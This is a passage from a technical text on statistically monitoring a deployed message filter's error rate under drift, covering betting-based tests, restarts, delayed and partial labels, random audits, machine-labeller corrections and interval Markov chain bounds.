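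A monitor that looks for any change in the data would not make these distinctions. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one such method, conformal test martingales, which measure how unusual each new example is compared with earlier ones. It behaved similarly when the error rate rose from 9% to 18%, which they counted as benign, and when it rose from 19% to 29%, which they counted as harmful. The evidence of a change can also fade, because new examples join the comparison sample and make later ones look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this by keeping the comparison sample fixed, but it still tests for changes in the data, whether or not they cause more errors.

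In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend the running-risk test to streams with few true labels. They too assume independent data points.

### How the average hides a new problem

Suppose the filter's current risk is 0.5% for 100,000 decisions and then jumps to 3%. After $m$ more decisions, the running risk is

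$$\frac{500+0.03m}{100{,}000+m},$$

which exceeds 1% only when $m$ is above 25,000. By then the filter has made about 750 errors since the jump, compared with 125 at the old rate. The lower limit of the confidence sequence takes even longer to pass 1%, about 34,000 decisions after the jump.

The delay grows with the length of the good period. After a million decisions at a 0.5% error rate, the running risk would reach the 1% limit only after another 250,000 decisions at 3%. The average can also stay high after a problem has ended. If a filter fails on 3% of its first 10,000 messages and an engineer then reduces the rate to 0.5%, the running risk stays above 1% for another 40,000 messages.

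### Betting against the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk itself and don't assume independence. For the filter, the hypothesis under test is that the current risk is at most 1% before every decision. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that failures will be more frequent than this. Before decision $i$, the bettor chooses a bet $\lambda_i$, using only past observations. The outcome then multiplies the wealth by

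$$1+\lambda_i\,(F_i-0.01).$$

The expected value of this factor, given the past, is $1+\lambda_i(q_i-0.01)$. If the hypothesis is true, this is at most 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow. This makes the wealth a test martingale (strictly, a supermartingale, because its expected value can fall). Keeping $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 100 prevents the wealth from becoming negative.

A bettor who stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the wealth reached 20 with a probability above 5%, the expected wealth would be more than 5% of 20, which is 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This bound is Ville's inequality, and it lets the analyst check the wealth after every decision and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

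The size of the bet affects only the speed of detection. If the true failure rate is 3%, wealth grows fastest with a fixed bet of

$$\lambda=\frac{0.03-0.01}{0.01\times0.99}\approx 2.02.$$

Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 3, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.9798. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a 3% failure rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate, so the wealth equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test of those two rates. Wald's test also stops when the ratio gets very low, but here monitoring continues. The limit on false alarms holds even if the risk varies between decisions, as long as it never exceeds 1%.

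At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

$$0.03\ln 3+0.97\ln 0.9798\approx 0.0132$$

per decision. It has to reach $\ln 20$, or 2.996, which takes about 230 decisions at this pace. The actual average is nearer 260, because the last failure usually carries the wealth past 20.

### The lost stake

The same test does much worse when the problem starts late. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.0148 per decision. After 100,000 decisions it is about −1,481, which means a wealth of around $10^{-643}$. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the bettor has to win all of this back before making any profit. At 0.0132 per decision, the alarm comes after about 113,000 more decisions. (A program that stored the wealth itself instead of its logarithm would round it to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.)

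In Timans and colleagues' general estimate, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the good period and shrinks with larger bets and more severe violations. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the same difficulty for tests of any change in the data. Before a change, the best bet is zero, and every other constant bet steadily reduces the test's wealth.

Spreading the stake over many constant bets avoids having to choose one. For streams of 0s and 1s, *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) shows how to do this with a fixed amount of computation per decision. But spreading the stake doesn't remove the delay. After $n$ decisions with $k$ failures, the logarithm of the wealth from a constant bet is at most $\lambda(k-0.01n)$, because $\ln(1+x)\leq x$, so no constant bet can be in profit while the overall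 share of failures is 1% or less. In the example, that share is expected to pass 1% only after 25,000 decisions at the higher rate, and even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would need about 29,000.

### Restarts and their price

Restarting the test gives the bettor a fresh stake. If the analyst knew when the jump would happen, a test started then would take the original 230 decisions. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the e-detector, a method for unknown jump times that starts a new test with a fresh dollar before every observation.

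Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that raises an alarm as soon as any one of these tests reaches its threshold. With so many tests, the chance of ever raising a false alarm can exceed 5%. The guarantee instead concerns the average time to the first false alarm, called the average run length, which is at least $c$ decisions if the threshold is $c$. While the current risk is at most 1%, none of the bets is favourable, so the expected total wealth at the alarm is no more than the expected amount invested. One test has reached $c$ dollars by then, so the total wealth is at least $c$, and the average amount invested must be at least $c$ too. Since one dollar is invested per decision, the alarm takes at least $c$ decisions on average.

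A threshold of 20 would thus guarantee an average of only 20 decisions before a false alarm. A threshold of one million raises that guarantee to one million decisions, and a test that starts at the jump then needs about 1,050 decisions to detect a rate of 3%. A false alarm still comes eventually. If the filter fails independently on 0.5% of messages, it will at some point fail 13 times in a row, which multiplies the newest test's wealth by 1.6 million.

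An analyst can also restart while keeping the lifetime limit of 5% by dividing the original stake among the tests. For example, a new test could start every 1,000 decisions, with the $k$-th receiving a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the stake. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total wealth. The 101st test starts after 100,000 decisions with 1/10,302 of the stake and must multiply it by about 206,000, which takes about 930 decisions at a failure rate of 3%. If each test instead received half as much as the one before, the 101st would need about 5,500 decisions. Podkopaev and Ramdas saw a similar effect when they divided an error allowance among repeated confidence intervals. Halving the allowance each time kept the intervals from shrinking as data accumulated, while shares proportional to $1/k^2$ allowed them to shrink.

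The table compares these methods when the error rate jumps to 3% after 100,000 decisions at 0.5%. The delays for the betting tests omit the small amount added when wealth overshoots the threshold.

| Method | Decisions from jump to alarm | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test with a fixed bet | about 113,000 | 5% chance of ever raising one |
| Confidence sequence for the running risk | about 34,000 | 5% chance of ever raising one |
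| New test at every decision, threshold one million | about 1,050 | Average of at least a million decisions before the first |
| New test every 1,000 decisions, divided stake | about 930, plus up to 1,000 until the next test starts | 5% chance of ever raising one |

### Adaptive bets and windows

Timans and colleagues adjust the bet to the evidence instead. Their formula uses the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of past outcomes. For a limit of 1%, the bet is

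$$\lambda=\frac{\hat\mu-0.01}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-0.01)^2},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 50. The bettor stakes nothing while the observed failure rate is below 1%, and so loses little in a good period. But if $\hat\mu$ covers the entire history, it too will typically stay below 1% for 25,000 decisions after the jump.

A sliding window solves this by estimating $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ from recent decisions only. With a window of 1,000, the expected value of $\hat\mu$ passes 1% about 200 decisions after the jump. The window also causes some unnecessary betting, because at a true rate of 0.5% it contains more than ten failures about 1.4% of the time. The formula's bets are also too small when failures are rare. At an observed rate of 3%, it gives a bet of 0.68 instead of 2.02, and detection from a fresh stake takes about 340 decisions instead of 230.

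If the window only sets the size of the bets, the 5% limit on false alarms still holds, because each bet depends only on the past. The limit no longer holds if the analyst also removes old wins and losses from the wealth, because each new window position is then effectively a new test. Timans and colleagues warn that windows make false alarms more likely when the retained evidence is misleading.

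### How the betting test performed

Timans and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of stream, with a risk limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. In the first, a detector had to separate ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers, and the share of house numbers rose in steps. In the second, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to recognise land use in images from the next five years. The third consisted of about 12,000 measurements from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor was gradually decaying. For each, they monitored many settings of the model's threshold and repeated the experiment 50 times.

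For comparison, they also raised an alarm whenever the observed error rate exceeded 10%, without using a confidence bound. The table shows average delays in steps, with one observation per step.

| Stream | Window | Delay, betting test | Delay, plain share of errors | Settings with too many false alarms, plain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | None | 563 | 408 | 4% |
| House numbers | 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
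| Satellite images | None | 262 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images | 365 | 239 | 137 | 3% |
| Gas turbine | None | 1,416 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Gas turbine | 200 | 419 | 293 | 0% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments. The window helped most with the turbine, which ran well for a long time before its condition got worse.

Timans and colleagues call the plain share of errors the "running risk". Comparing against it doesn't show how often Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises false alarms, because that test includes a confidence bound. A test based on an empirical-Bernstein bound, a type Podkopaev and Ramdas also use, is a closer comparison. It raised no false alarms either, but took 807 steps on the house-number stream without a window, compared with 563 for the betting test.

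These delays would be much longer for the filter. With a 10% limit and a 10% chance of a false alarm, a fresh test with the best fixed bet detects a true rate of 30% after about 15 decisions. With a 1% limit and a true rate of 3%, it takes about 175. The experiments also supplied every true label immediately and ran for at most about 12,000 steps, so they don't show how the method performs after 100,000 good decisions.

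### What an alarm and silence mean

An alarm from the betting test is evidence that the current risk exceeded 1% at some time, because the chance of an alarm would otherwise be at most 5%. The alarm doesn't show when the violation occurred or whether it is continuing. An alarm from the running-risk test is stronger evidence because it means that the average risk exceeded 1%, which can happen only if the current risk did so at least once.

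Neither alarm shows that the long-run promise is broken. In the running example, the current risk is about 5% in every hard stretch, although the long-run rate is 0.909%. Over a hard stretch of average length, the wealth of a fresh test with the fixed bet typically grows by a factor of about 35, which is enough for an alarm. The alarm would correctly indicate a high current risk, but the long-run promise would still hold.

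The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the current risk is within the limit, because the fixed-bet test would usually take more than 100,000 decisions to raise one after the jump to 3%. With 500 failures in 100,000 decisions, a confidence sequence puts an upper bound of 0.61% on the running risk, which gives some reassurance about the past. But those decisions could include 1,000 recent ones with a risk of 5%, which would account for only about 50 of the failures.

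The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about later decisions. If the distribution were fixed, the analyst could reverse the bets, multiplying the wealth by $1+\lambda_i(0.01-F_i)$, and gather evidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. That conclusion would also hold for future decisions. Timans and colleagues point out that it doesn't carry over to a shifting stream, where stronger assurances would need additional restrictions, such as limits on how large a shift can be or how fast it can grow. Without such restrictions, neither an alarm nor any period without one determines the long-run rate.

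## Checking the rate when true labels are late or missing

The bounds in the last three sections assume we know the failure stream, but nobody can record a 0 or a 1 until the message's true label is known. Labels can arrive immediately or late, and for all decisions or only some. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* describes late, partial labels as the least studied combination. This combination is probably the most common for a message filter.

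### Late labels

Late labels delay the alarm in a betting test, but the limit on false alarms still holds if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this, assuming that failures are independent. The analyst updates the test's wealth in the order labels arrive and fixes each bet before the next batch comes in.

In practice, the delay before a label arrives often depends on whether the decision was correct. Suppose users report missed messages within a day, while a correct decision counts as confirmed only after a month without complaints. All the labels that arrive in the first month are then failures, so the estimated failure rate is too high. If every decision instead counts as correct until a complaint arrives, the estimated rate for the most recent decisions is too low. An analyst can avoid both errors by labeling every decision at the same age,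 say after 60 days, but any change in the failure rate then goes unseen for that long. If the filter handles 10,000 messages a day and its failure rate jumps to 3%, it will make 18,000 errors before the analyst labels any decision made after the jump.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how label delay affects a detector that fires when precision falls by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after the model began to degrade when labels were immediate, but never fired when they arrived a month late. However, that delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps.

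Provisional labels can also fill the gap. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* counts each pending decision using the model's own class probabilities. If the filter passes a message to which it assigns a 2% probability of being harmful, that message adds 0.02 failures until its label arrives. The count is only as accurate as those probabilities. If 10% of such messages are now harmful because spammers have changed their wording, the provisional count is a fifth of what it should be. In experiments on real data, the correction recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

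### Labels only for flagged messages

Many platforms have people review the messages that a filter blocks, because senders appeal and few messages are blocked. Suppose 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, reach the filter that passes 20% of harmful messages and blocks 0.3% of harmless ones. The second row of the table shows the same traffic after spammers find wording that gets 80% of harmful messages through.

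| Share of harmful messages missed | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, blocked | Error rate found by reviewing blocked messages | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 200 | 297 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 200 | 800 | 297 | 0.30% | 1.10% |

The true rate more than doubles and exceeds the promised 1% limit, but the reviewers find the same 297 errors as before. The only visible change is a drop in blocked messages from 1,097 to 497, which could easily be mistaken for a fall in spam.

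Reviewers already see every blocked message, so reviewing more of them can't help. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the plain average of the checked cases can stay biased, even with infinitely many checks, if the choice of cases to check depends on anything that predicts the outcome, such as a model's uncertainty.

### Random audits

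The remedy is to let chance decide which messages people check, with probabilities that the analyst knows. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of auditing decision $i$, fixed before anyone knows the true label, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of failures is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,F_i}{\pi_i}.$$

For any given message, $R_i/\pi_i$ is 1 on average, so each term has expected value $F_i$. This holds even if the decisions are dependent or the distribution changes, so it also applies to drifting streams. However, every $\pi_i$ must be above zero, including for messages the filter passed with high confidence.

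Suppose the operator in the running example audits 2% of decisions. In 100,000 decisions, about 909 fail. The operator audits about 2,000 decisions and finds about 18 of these failures, each of which counts as 50. The number found can easily be as low as 10 or as high as 26 by chance, so the estimated failure rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.3%.

With every label available, the confidence sequence for the running risk needed about 230,000 decisions to bring its upper limit below 1%. It now needs that many audited decisions, which means 11.5 million decisions in total. At 10,000 messages a day, the wait grows from 23 days to just over three years. The audits would cost $46,000 at $0.20 per review, the price Ao and colleagues use as an example. Alarms are also 50 times slower. A fresh betting test that detects a jump to 3% after about 230 labelled decisions would need about 11,500 decisions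 in total, of which about 345 would fail.

Auditing has less effect on checking the long-run rate if the regime probabilities are fixed, because the audited messages are spread out across the stream. Distinguishing a rate of 0.909% from 1% takes about 45,000 audits over 2.2 million messages. This requires 12 times as many messages as full labelling, but only a quarter as many labels.

Auditing suspicious messages at a higher rate gives a more precise estimate from the same number of audits. Suppose an easily computed score picks out a suspicious tenth of all messages, which contains 80% of the failures. The operator could audit 8% of those and 1.33% of the rest, which is still 2% overall. This halves the variance of the estimate, and so halves the time needed to reach a given precision. Each audited decision must be weighted by the inverse of its audit probability, because about 3% of the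 audited decisions will be failures, more than three times the true rate.

The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns such probabilities as the stream proceeds. It audits most where a language model's judgments leave the human label most uncertain, but keeps the probability of an audit at or above a set minimum. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels for a confidence sequence 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. That width is ten times the filter's 1% allowance. The validity proof also assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution.

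### Adding machine-made labels

A language model can label every message for a fraction of the cost of human review. In the method that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, these labels supply most of the data, and a few true labels correct them. In each short period $t$, people label a few decisions and a machine labels all of them. The estimated failure rate for the period is

$$\hat R_t=\eta_t\,\bar M_t^{\text{rest}}+\bar F_t^{\text{audited}}-\eta_t\,\bar M_t^{\text{audited}}.$$

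Here $\bar F$ is the true share of failures among the audited decisions, and $\bar M$ is the share of decisions that the machine marks as failures, in the audited group or in the rest. $\eta_t$ sets how much weight the machine's labels get. Averaging $\hat R_t$ over all periods estimates the running risk.

Suppose the machine catches every failure in the running example but also marks 1% of correct decisions as failures. It then marks 1.9% of all decisions. An audit of 2,000 decisions includes 22 failures instead of the expected 18, so the audit alone gives an estimate of 1.1%. The machine marks those 22 and 20 others, or 2.1% of the audited group. This is 0.2 percentage points above its overall rate because the sample has more failures than expected. With $\eta=1$, the combined estimate subtracts that excess from the audit's estimate, giving 1.9% + 1.1% − 2.1% = 0.9%.

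The two machine terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average, however inaccurate the machine is. This requires the audited decisions to be a random sample from the period, so labels for blocked messages alone would not be enough. It also requires the analyst to choose $\eta_t$ using only earlier data.

The alarm rule is Podkopaev and Ramdas's. The limits on the original risk and the running risk each have an error probability, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most the sum of the two. This bound doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

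Zhang and colleagues tested this with one true label and 15 machine labels per step, and set the permitted false-alarm probability at 25%. In the first task, a small network classified images that became noisier over time, and a larger network supplied the machine labels. In the second, a small language model answered increasingly difficult questions.

| Task | Step at which the risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with machine labels added |
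|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Difficult questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The delay fell by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better labellers shortened it more. Across five language models used to label the answers, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest. Having the network label its own images, using its confidence, brought the alarm forward from step 790 to step 760.

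The choice of $\eta$ matters a good deal when failures are rare. With the machine labeller above and $\eta=1$, the combined estimate would have a variance about 13% higher than the audit's alone, because the machine's false marks are as common as the failures. The best value of $\eta$, about 0.47, makes the variance 46% lower than the audit's alone, so by the normal approximation the operator would need just over half as many true labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating $\eta$ from recent data for this reason. They also point out that using the machine widens the estimate's possible range to between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. The confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range, so a poor labeller can delay the alarm.

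### Monitoring without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, had earlier tried to do without true labels after deployment altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input.
2. On labelled data, choose a threshold for the estimated error so that most inputs above it really do have high errors, and record how often the threshold is wrong.
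3. After deployment, track the share of inputs above the threshold, subtract the recorded share of mistakes, and raise an alarm if a lower confidence limit on the result exceeds its original level.

The second model's error estimates can be imprecise as long as they still rank high errors above low ones after the inputs shift. Specifically, the false-alarm guarantee assumes that the average share of inputs that are above the threshold but have low errors never exceeds its value before deployment. In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, this assumption held only about half of the time. They regard the violations as harmless because the excess was often below one percentage point, but the filter's entire error allowance is only one percentage point.

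The method did well at the coarser task it was built for, detecting harmful shifts. On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the estimated errors as true errors detected only 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data, with classifiers trained in one state and used in others, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts with about 2% false alarms.

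Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. If an innocent phrase becomes a code word for a fraud, the messages and the estimated errors look the same as before. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, had already warned that no method can detect such a change from inputs alone. Their monitor used unusual inputs to decide when to request more labels, but also capped the time between requests so that it kept checking even when the inputs looked normal. On eight data streams, it gave a better balance of accuracy and labelling cost than either a fixed schedule or requests triggered only by unusual inputs.

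MLDEMON's theoretical guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the distribution can drift. In the experiments, it estimated accuracy from only the latest 15 labels. In the running example, a random sample of 15 decisions contains no failures 87% of the time.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

So far, the audited labels have been correct. Suppose instead that a labeller marks a share $s$ of true failures as failures and also wrongly marks a share $f$ of correct decisions. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the measured rate will be

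$$m=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

If a filter fails on 1% of decisions, and the labeller catches every failure but also wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions as failures, the measured failure rate is 1% + 0.99% = 1.99%, about twice the true rate. More labels only narrow the interval around 1.99%. Even a perfect filter would appear to fail 1% of the time. A human reviewer with the same error rates would cause the same bias.

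Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use for their detector of unusual inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in this form for failure rates:

$$\theta=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Here the correction gives (1.99% − 1%)/(100% − 1%) = 1%. But estimating $f$ requires decisions with known labels. If the machine labeller wrongly marks 20 of 2,000 correct decisions as failures, the 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.61% to 1.54%, and the corrected failure rate ranges from 0.46% to 1.39%. A direct audit that found 20 failures in 2,000 decisions would have given almost the same uncertainty without a machine labeller.

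*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this correction helps most when about half of all answers are correct, which is far from the filter's situation. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven language models tested as judges made the corrected estimate more precise than using the human labels directly, though one did on an easier benchmark.

When failures are rare, a second review of the marked cases improves the estimate and takes little extra work. In an audit of 2,000 decisions, the labeller marks only about 40 as failures. If a second reviewer also wrongly accepts 1% of false marks, independently of the first, the measured rate drops from 1.99% to 1.01%. The second review doesn't catch failures that the first labeller missed.

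### Labellers that change or share the filter's blind spots

The correction remains valid when the filter's failure rate changes, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by the common practice of using the same judge and instructions throughout. But $s$ and $f$ may change if a provider updates the model behind the labeller or if new kinds of message confuse the labeller. The table applies the old values, $s=100\%$ and $f=1\%$, after such changes.

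| What happened | True failure rate | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1.99% | 1.00% |
| The labeller's false marks rise to 2% | 1% | 2.98% | 2.00% |
| The filter fails twice as often, and the labeller now misses half of the failures | 2% | 1.98% | 0.99% |

The second row would cause a false alarm, and the third would hide a real problem almost completely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that outdated error rates do more damage as $s-f$ shrinks. In a test with biology questions, $s-f$ for the same judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Error rates measured on one classifier may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if the labeller hasn't changed.

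A labeller can also make the same mistakes as the classifier it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models used as judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Suppose 0.8% of a filter's decisions are failures that the labeller recognises, and another 0.5% are harmful messages in a new wording that both systems classify as harmless. The true error rate is 1.3%, but the corrected estimate stays at about 0.8%.

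Adding more machine labellers helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found their errors about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

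Sometimes errors are detected but never counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model judging the conversations had often detected problems, but its scores did not affect the final verdict. When a check always reports zero failures, no statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from its reports.

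Random human audits can expose a blind spot shared by the filter and the labeller, provided they include messages that both classify as harmless. If 0.5% of all messages fall into the blind spot, a 95% chance of finding at least one of them takes about 600 audits. At an audit rate of 2%, 600 audits require 30,000 messages.

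## Making a claim about future errors under drift

Even complete and correct labels describe only past decisions, but a customer who relies on the 1% promise cares mostly about future ones. If there is no limit on how inputs can drift, no record of a fixed filter's performance supports a claim about its future failure rate.

### Two futures with the same past

Suppose a procedure reads the first $n$ decisions and may then certify that at most 1% of decisions will fail in the long run. The probability of a false certificate must be at most 5% under any drift. In one scenario, the filter fails on 0.5% of messages forever. In another, it fails at the same rate for the first $n$ messages, and then spammers find wording that it always gets wrong.

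The first $n$ decisions have the same distribution in both worlds, so the procedure issues the certificate with the same probability in both. In the second world the certificate is false, so this probability can be at most 5%. The procedure therefore certifies the excellent filter of the first world at most 5% of the time too, which is no better than ignoring the data and issuing a certificate at random with probability 5%. A longer or richer record doesn't help, because the argument holds for every $n$ and for anything the analyst could observe before the change.

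Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a coin that always lands tails but may switch at any time to always landing heads.

The $n$-th decision can change the share of failures so far by at most $1/n$, so once the record is long, we can bound this share for the near future without any assumption. After a million decisions with 9,090 failures, the share stays at or below 1% for the next 919 decisions even if all of them fail, so the bound is of little use to a customer who receives those decisions.

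A useful claim about the future needs either an assumption that limits the drift or a system that adjusts its answers as errors occur.

### Assumptions that permit prediction

Cano and colleagues study coins whose probability of heads can change after every toss, and what a monitor can bound under different assumptions about that change. They write about fairness, but a classifier's sequence of failures and successes has the same form. The table restates their cases for a filter.

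| Assumption about the failure probability | What a monitor can bound |
|---|---|
| None | The share of failures so far, by counting |
| It never changes | Failure rates over any future period and in the long run |
| It follows a Markov chain with finitely many values that all keep recurring, and the analyst sees which value applies | Expected rates over future periods of fixed length |
| The same, but the values are hidden, the chain starts in its stationary distribution and doesn't cycle, and the analyst knows a bound on its mixing time | The long-run rate, but not rates over shorter periods |
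| Each outcome changes it by a known amount | The current failure probability and the average so far |

As an example of the last case, suppose senders copy every harmful message that gets through, so each failure raises the failure probability by 0.0001. The analyst knows this figure but not the initial probability. If the analyst subtracts the accumulated rise from each outcome, every term in the resulting series has the initial probability as its expected value. The analyst can then average the series, calculate an interval and add the accumulated rise back.

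In every case except the first, some quantity, such as a transition probability or the size of a change, stays fixed while the outcomes vary. Past data are informative about the future only through that quantity.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

A weaker assumption is that the transition probabilities can move only within set limits. A model with such limits is an interval Markov chain, and robust model checking finds the best and worst values of a property within them. The earlier braking model was also an interval Markov chain, but its intervals allowed for sampling error rather than drift.

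In the running example, let only the probability $a$ of switching from the ordinary to the hard regime vary. Suppose it is fixed but unknown, somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.002. The long-run failure rate is

$$0.5\%+4.5\%\times\frac{a}{a+0.01}.$$

| Probability of entering the hard regime | Long-run failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.71% |
| 0.001 (the original value) | 0.909% |
| 0.00125 | 1% |
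| 0.002 | 1.25% |

The promise fails if $a$ rises from 0.001 to above 0.00125, an increase of only a quarter. Spammers would then be finding effective new wording more than once in every 800 ordinary messages, instead of once in 1,000.

For larger models, the program chooses the worst permitted probabilities in each state. It first gives every successor its lowest permitted probability, then distributes the remainder, starting with the successor that leads to the most failures. From the ordinary regime, the lowest probabilities are 0.0005 for switching and 0.998 for staying. The remaining 0.0015 goes to switching, which brings it to 0.002. The program repeats this for all states until the calculated values settle.

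Intervals can be too pessimistic because they let each probability vary separately. Suppose the probability of leaving the hard regime also varies, between 0.005 and 0.02. The long-run rate then ranges from 0.61% to 1.79%. But the probabilities of entering and leaving may change only because spammers and engineers speed up or slow down together. If leaving stays ten times as probable as entering, the rate stays at 0.909%. A parametric Markov chain can express this link by using the same parameter in several transition probabilities.

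Badings (2025) uses parametric models to develop verification methods for systems with uncertain transition probabilities. *PRESTO* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) uses parametric model checking to predict disruptions before the system violates a requirement. For the filter, this would mean estimating $a$ continually and acting before it reaches 0.00125.

### Fixed but unknown, or changing at every step

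An interval from 0.0005 to 0.002 can mean that $a$ has one fixed, unknown value, or that it can take a new value in this range after every message. The worst long-run rate is 1.25% either way, because an opponent who can change $a$ maximizes the rate by choosing 0.002 every time. More generally, in any finite interval chain where the opponent chooses the probabilities separately for each state, changing them over time cannot raise the long-run failure rate above what the worst fixed values give.

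If $a$ can change, the share of failures also need not converge, since $a$ could alternate between high and low values for longer and longer periods. The two readings can also give different probabilities over limited periods. For example, the chance that a trial of 1,000 messages contains none from the hard regime and the next 1,000 contain at least one is at most 25% if $a$ is fixed, but 52% if $a$ is 0.0005 during the trial and 0.002 afterwards.

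The difference matters most when the analyst tries to learn from data. A longer log gives a better estimate of a fixed value, so the interval can shrink. If the value can change at every step, the analyst can only estimate its past average from the log, and the next value can still lie anywhere in the original interval.

### How sensitive the long-run rate is

Specifying a separate interval for each transition can be impractical in a large model. In *Verifying the Long-Run Behavior of Probabilistic System Models* (2018), Serrano Llerena, Böhme and colleagues instead have the analyst specify only the total perturbation $\delta$, the sum of the absolute changes in all transition probabilities.

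The first step is to calculate how fast a state's long-run share responds to a small change in each transition probability. The probabilities leaving a state must add up to 1, so a rise in one requires a fall in another. For a total change of $\delta$, the most damaging shift moves $\delta/2$ from the transition with the lowest response to the one with the highest. The condition number $\kappa$ is half the difference between these responses, and the long-run share should stay within $\kappa\delta$ of its original value.

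For the failure rate in the running example, $\kappa$ is 1.86 if only the transitions from the ordinary regime are uncertain. Raising $a$ from 0.001 to 0.002 also lowers the probability of staying by 0.001, so $\delta$ is 0.002. The upper bound is 0.909% + 0.372% = 1.28%, close to the true value of 1.25%.

However, the method approximates a curve with a straight line, so the bound is reliable only for small changes. Suppose instead that the probability of leaving the hard regime falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so hard stretches last twice as long. If only that regime's transitions are treated as uncertain, the upper bound is 1.10%, but the true error rate is again 1.25%.

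In the published experiments, the bounds held but were much larger than the changes observed. One model described how visitors moved between 17 categories of pages on msnbc.com, based on 989,818 page sequences from one day in 1999. With a total perturbation of 0.0015, the front page's long-run share changed by about 0.003 percentage points, while the bound was 0.6 points. For a category with a share of only 0.84%, the bound was 2.1 points. In a model of function calls in the word-counting program `wc`, the most frequent function's share fell by 0.68 points, while the bound was 4.3 points.

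Serrano Llerena and colleagues distributed the total perturbation in one way and didn't search for the worst one, so part of the gap may come from easy tests. Either way, with a margin of two percentage points, we can't tell whether a failure rate is below 1%.

### Updating the model after a change

A model checker can also keep running during operation, with intervals that follow the data. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, combine this with a search for sudden changes:

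1. The analyst states a range of prior guesses for a transition probability and says how many imaginary observations they are worth. The program combines these with real observations. With guesses from 0.2 to 0.4, worth at most 300 observations, and a transition that occurred in 150 of 500 cases, the interval is 0.26 to 0.34.
2. The interval normally narrows as data arrive. If the observed frequency leaves the prior range, it widens, and this triggers a closer analysis.
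3. The program estimates when the change happened by comparing how well different change points explain the data.
4. It derives new prior ranges from the observations after that point and recalculates the later intervals. The model checker then checks the requirements again.

Step 1 uses the prior ranges from their main experiments. In the simulations below, the transition probability started at 0.3 and changed after 500 observations.

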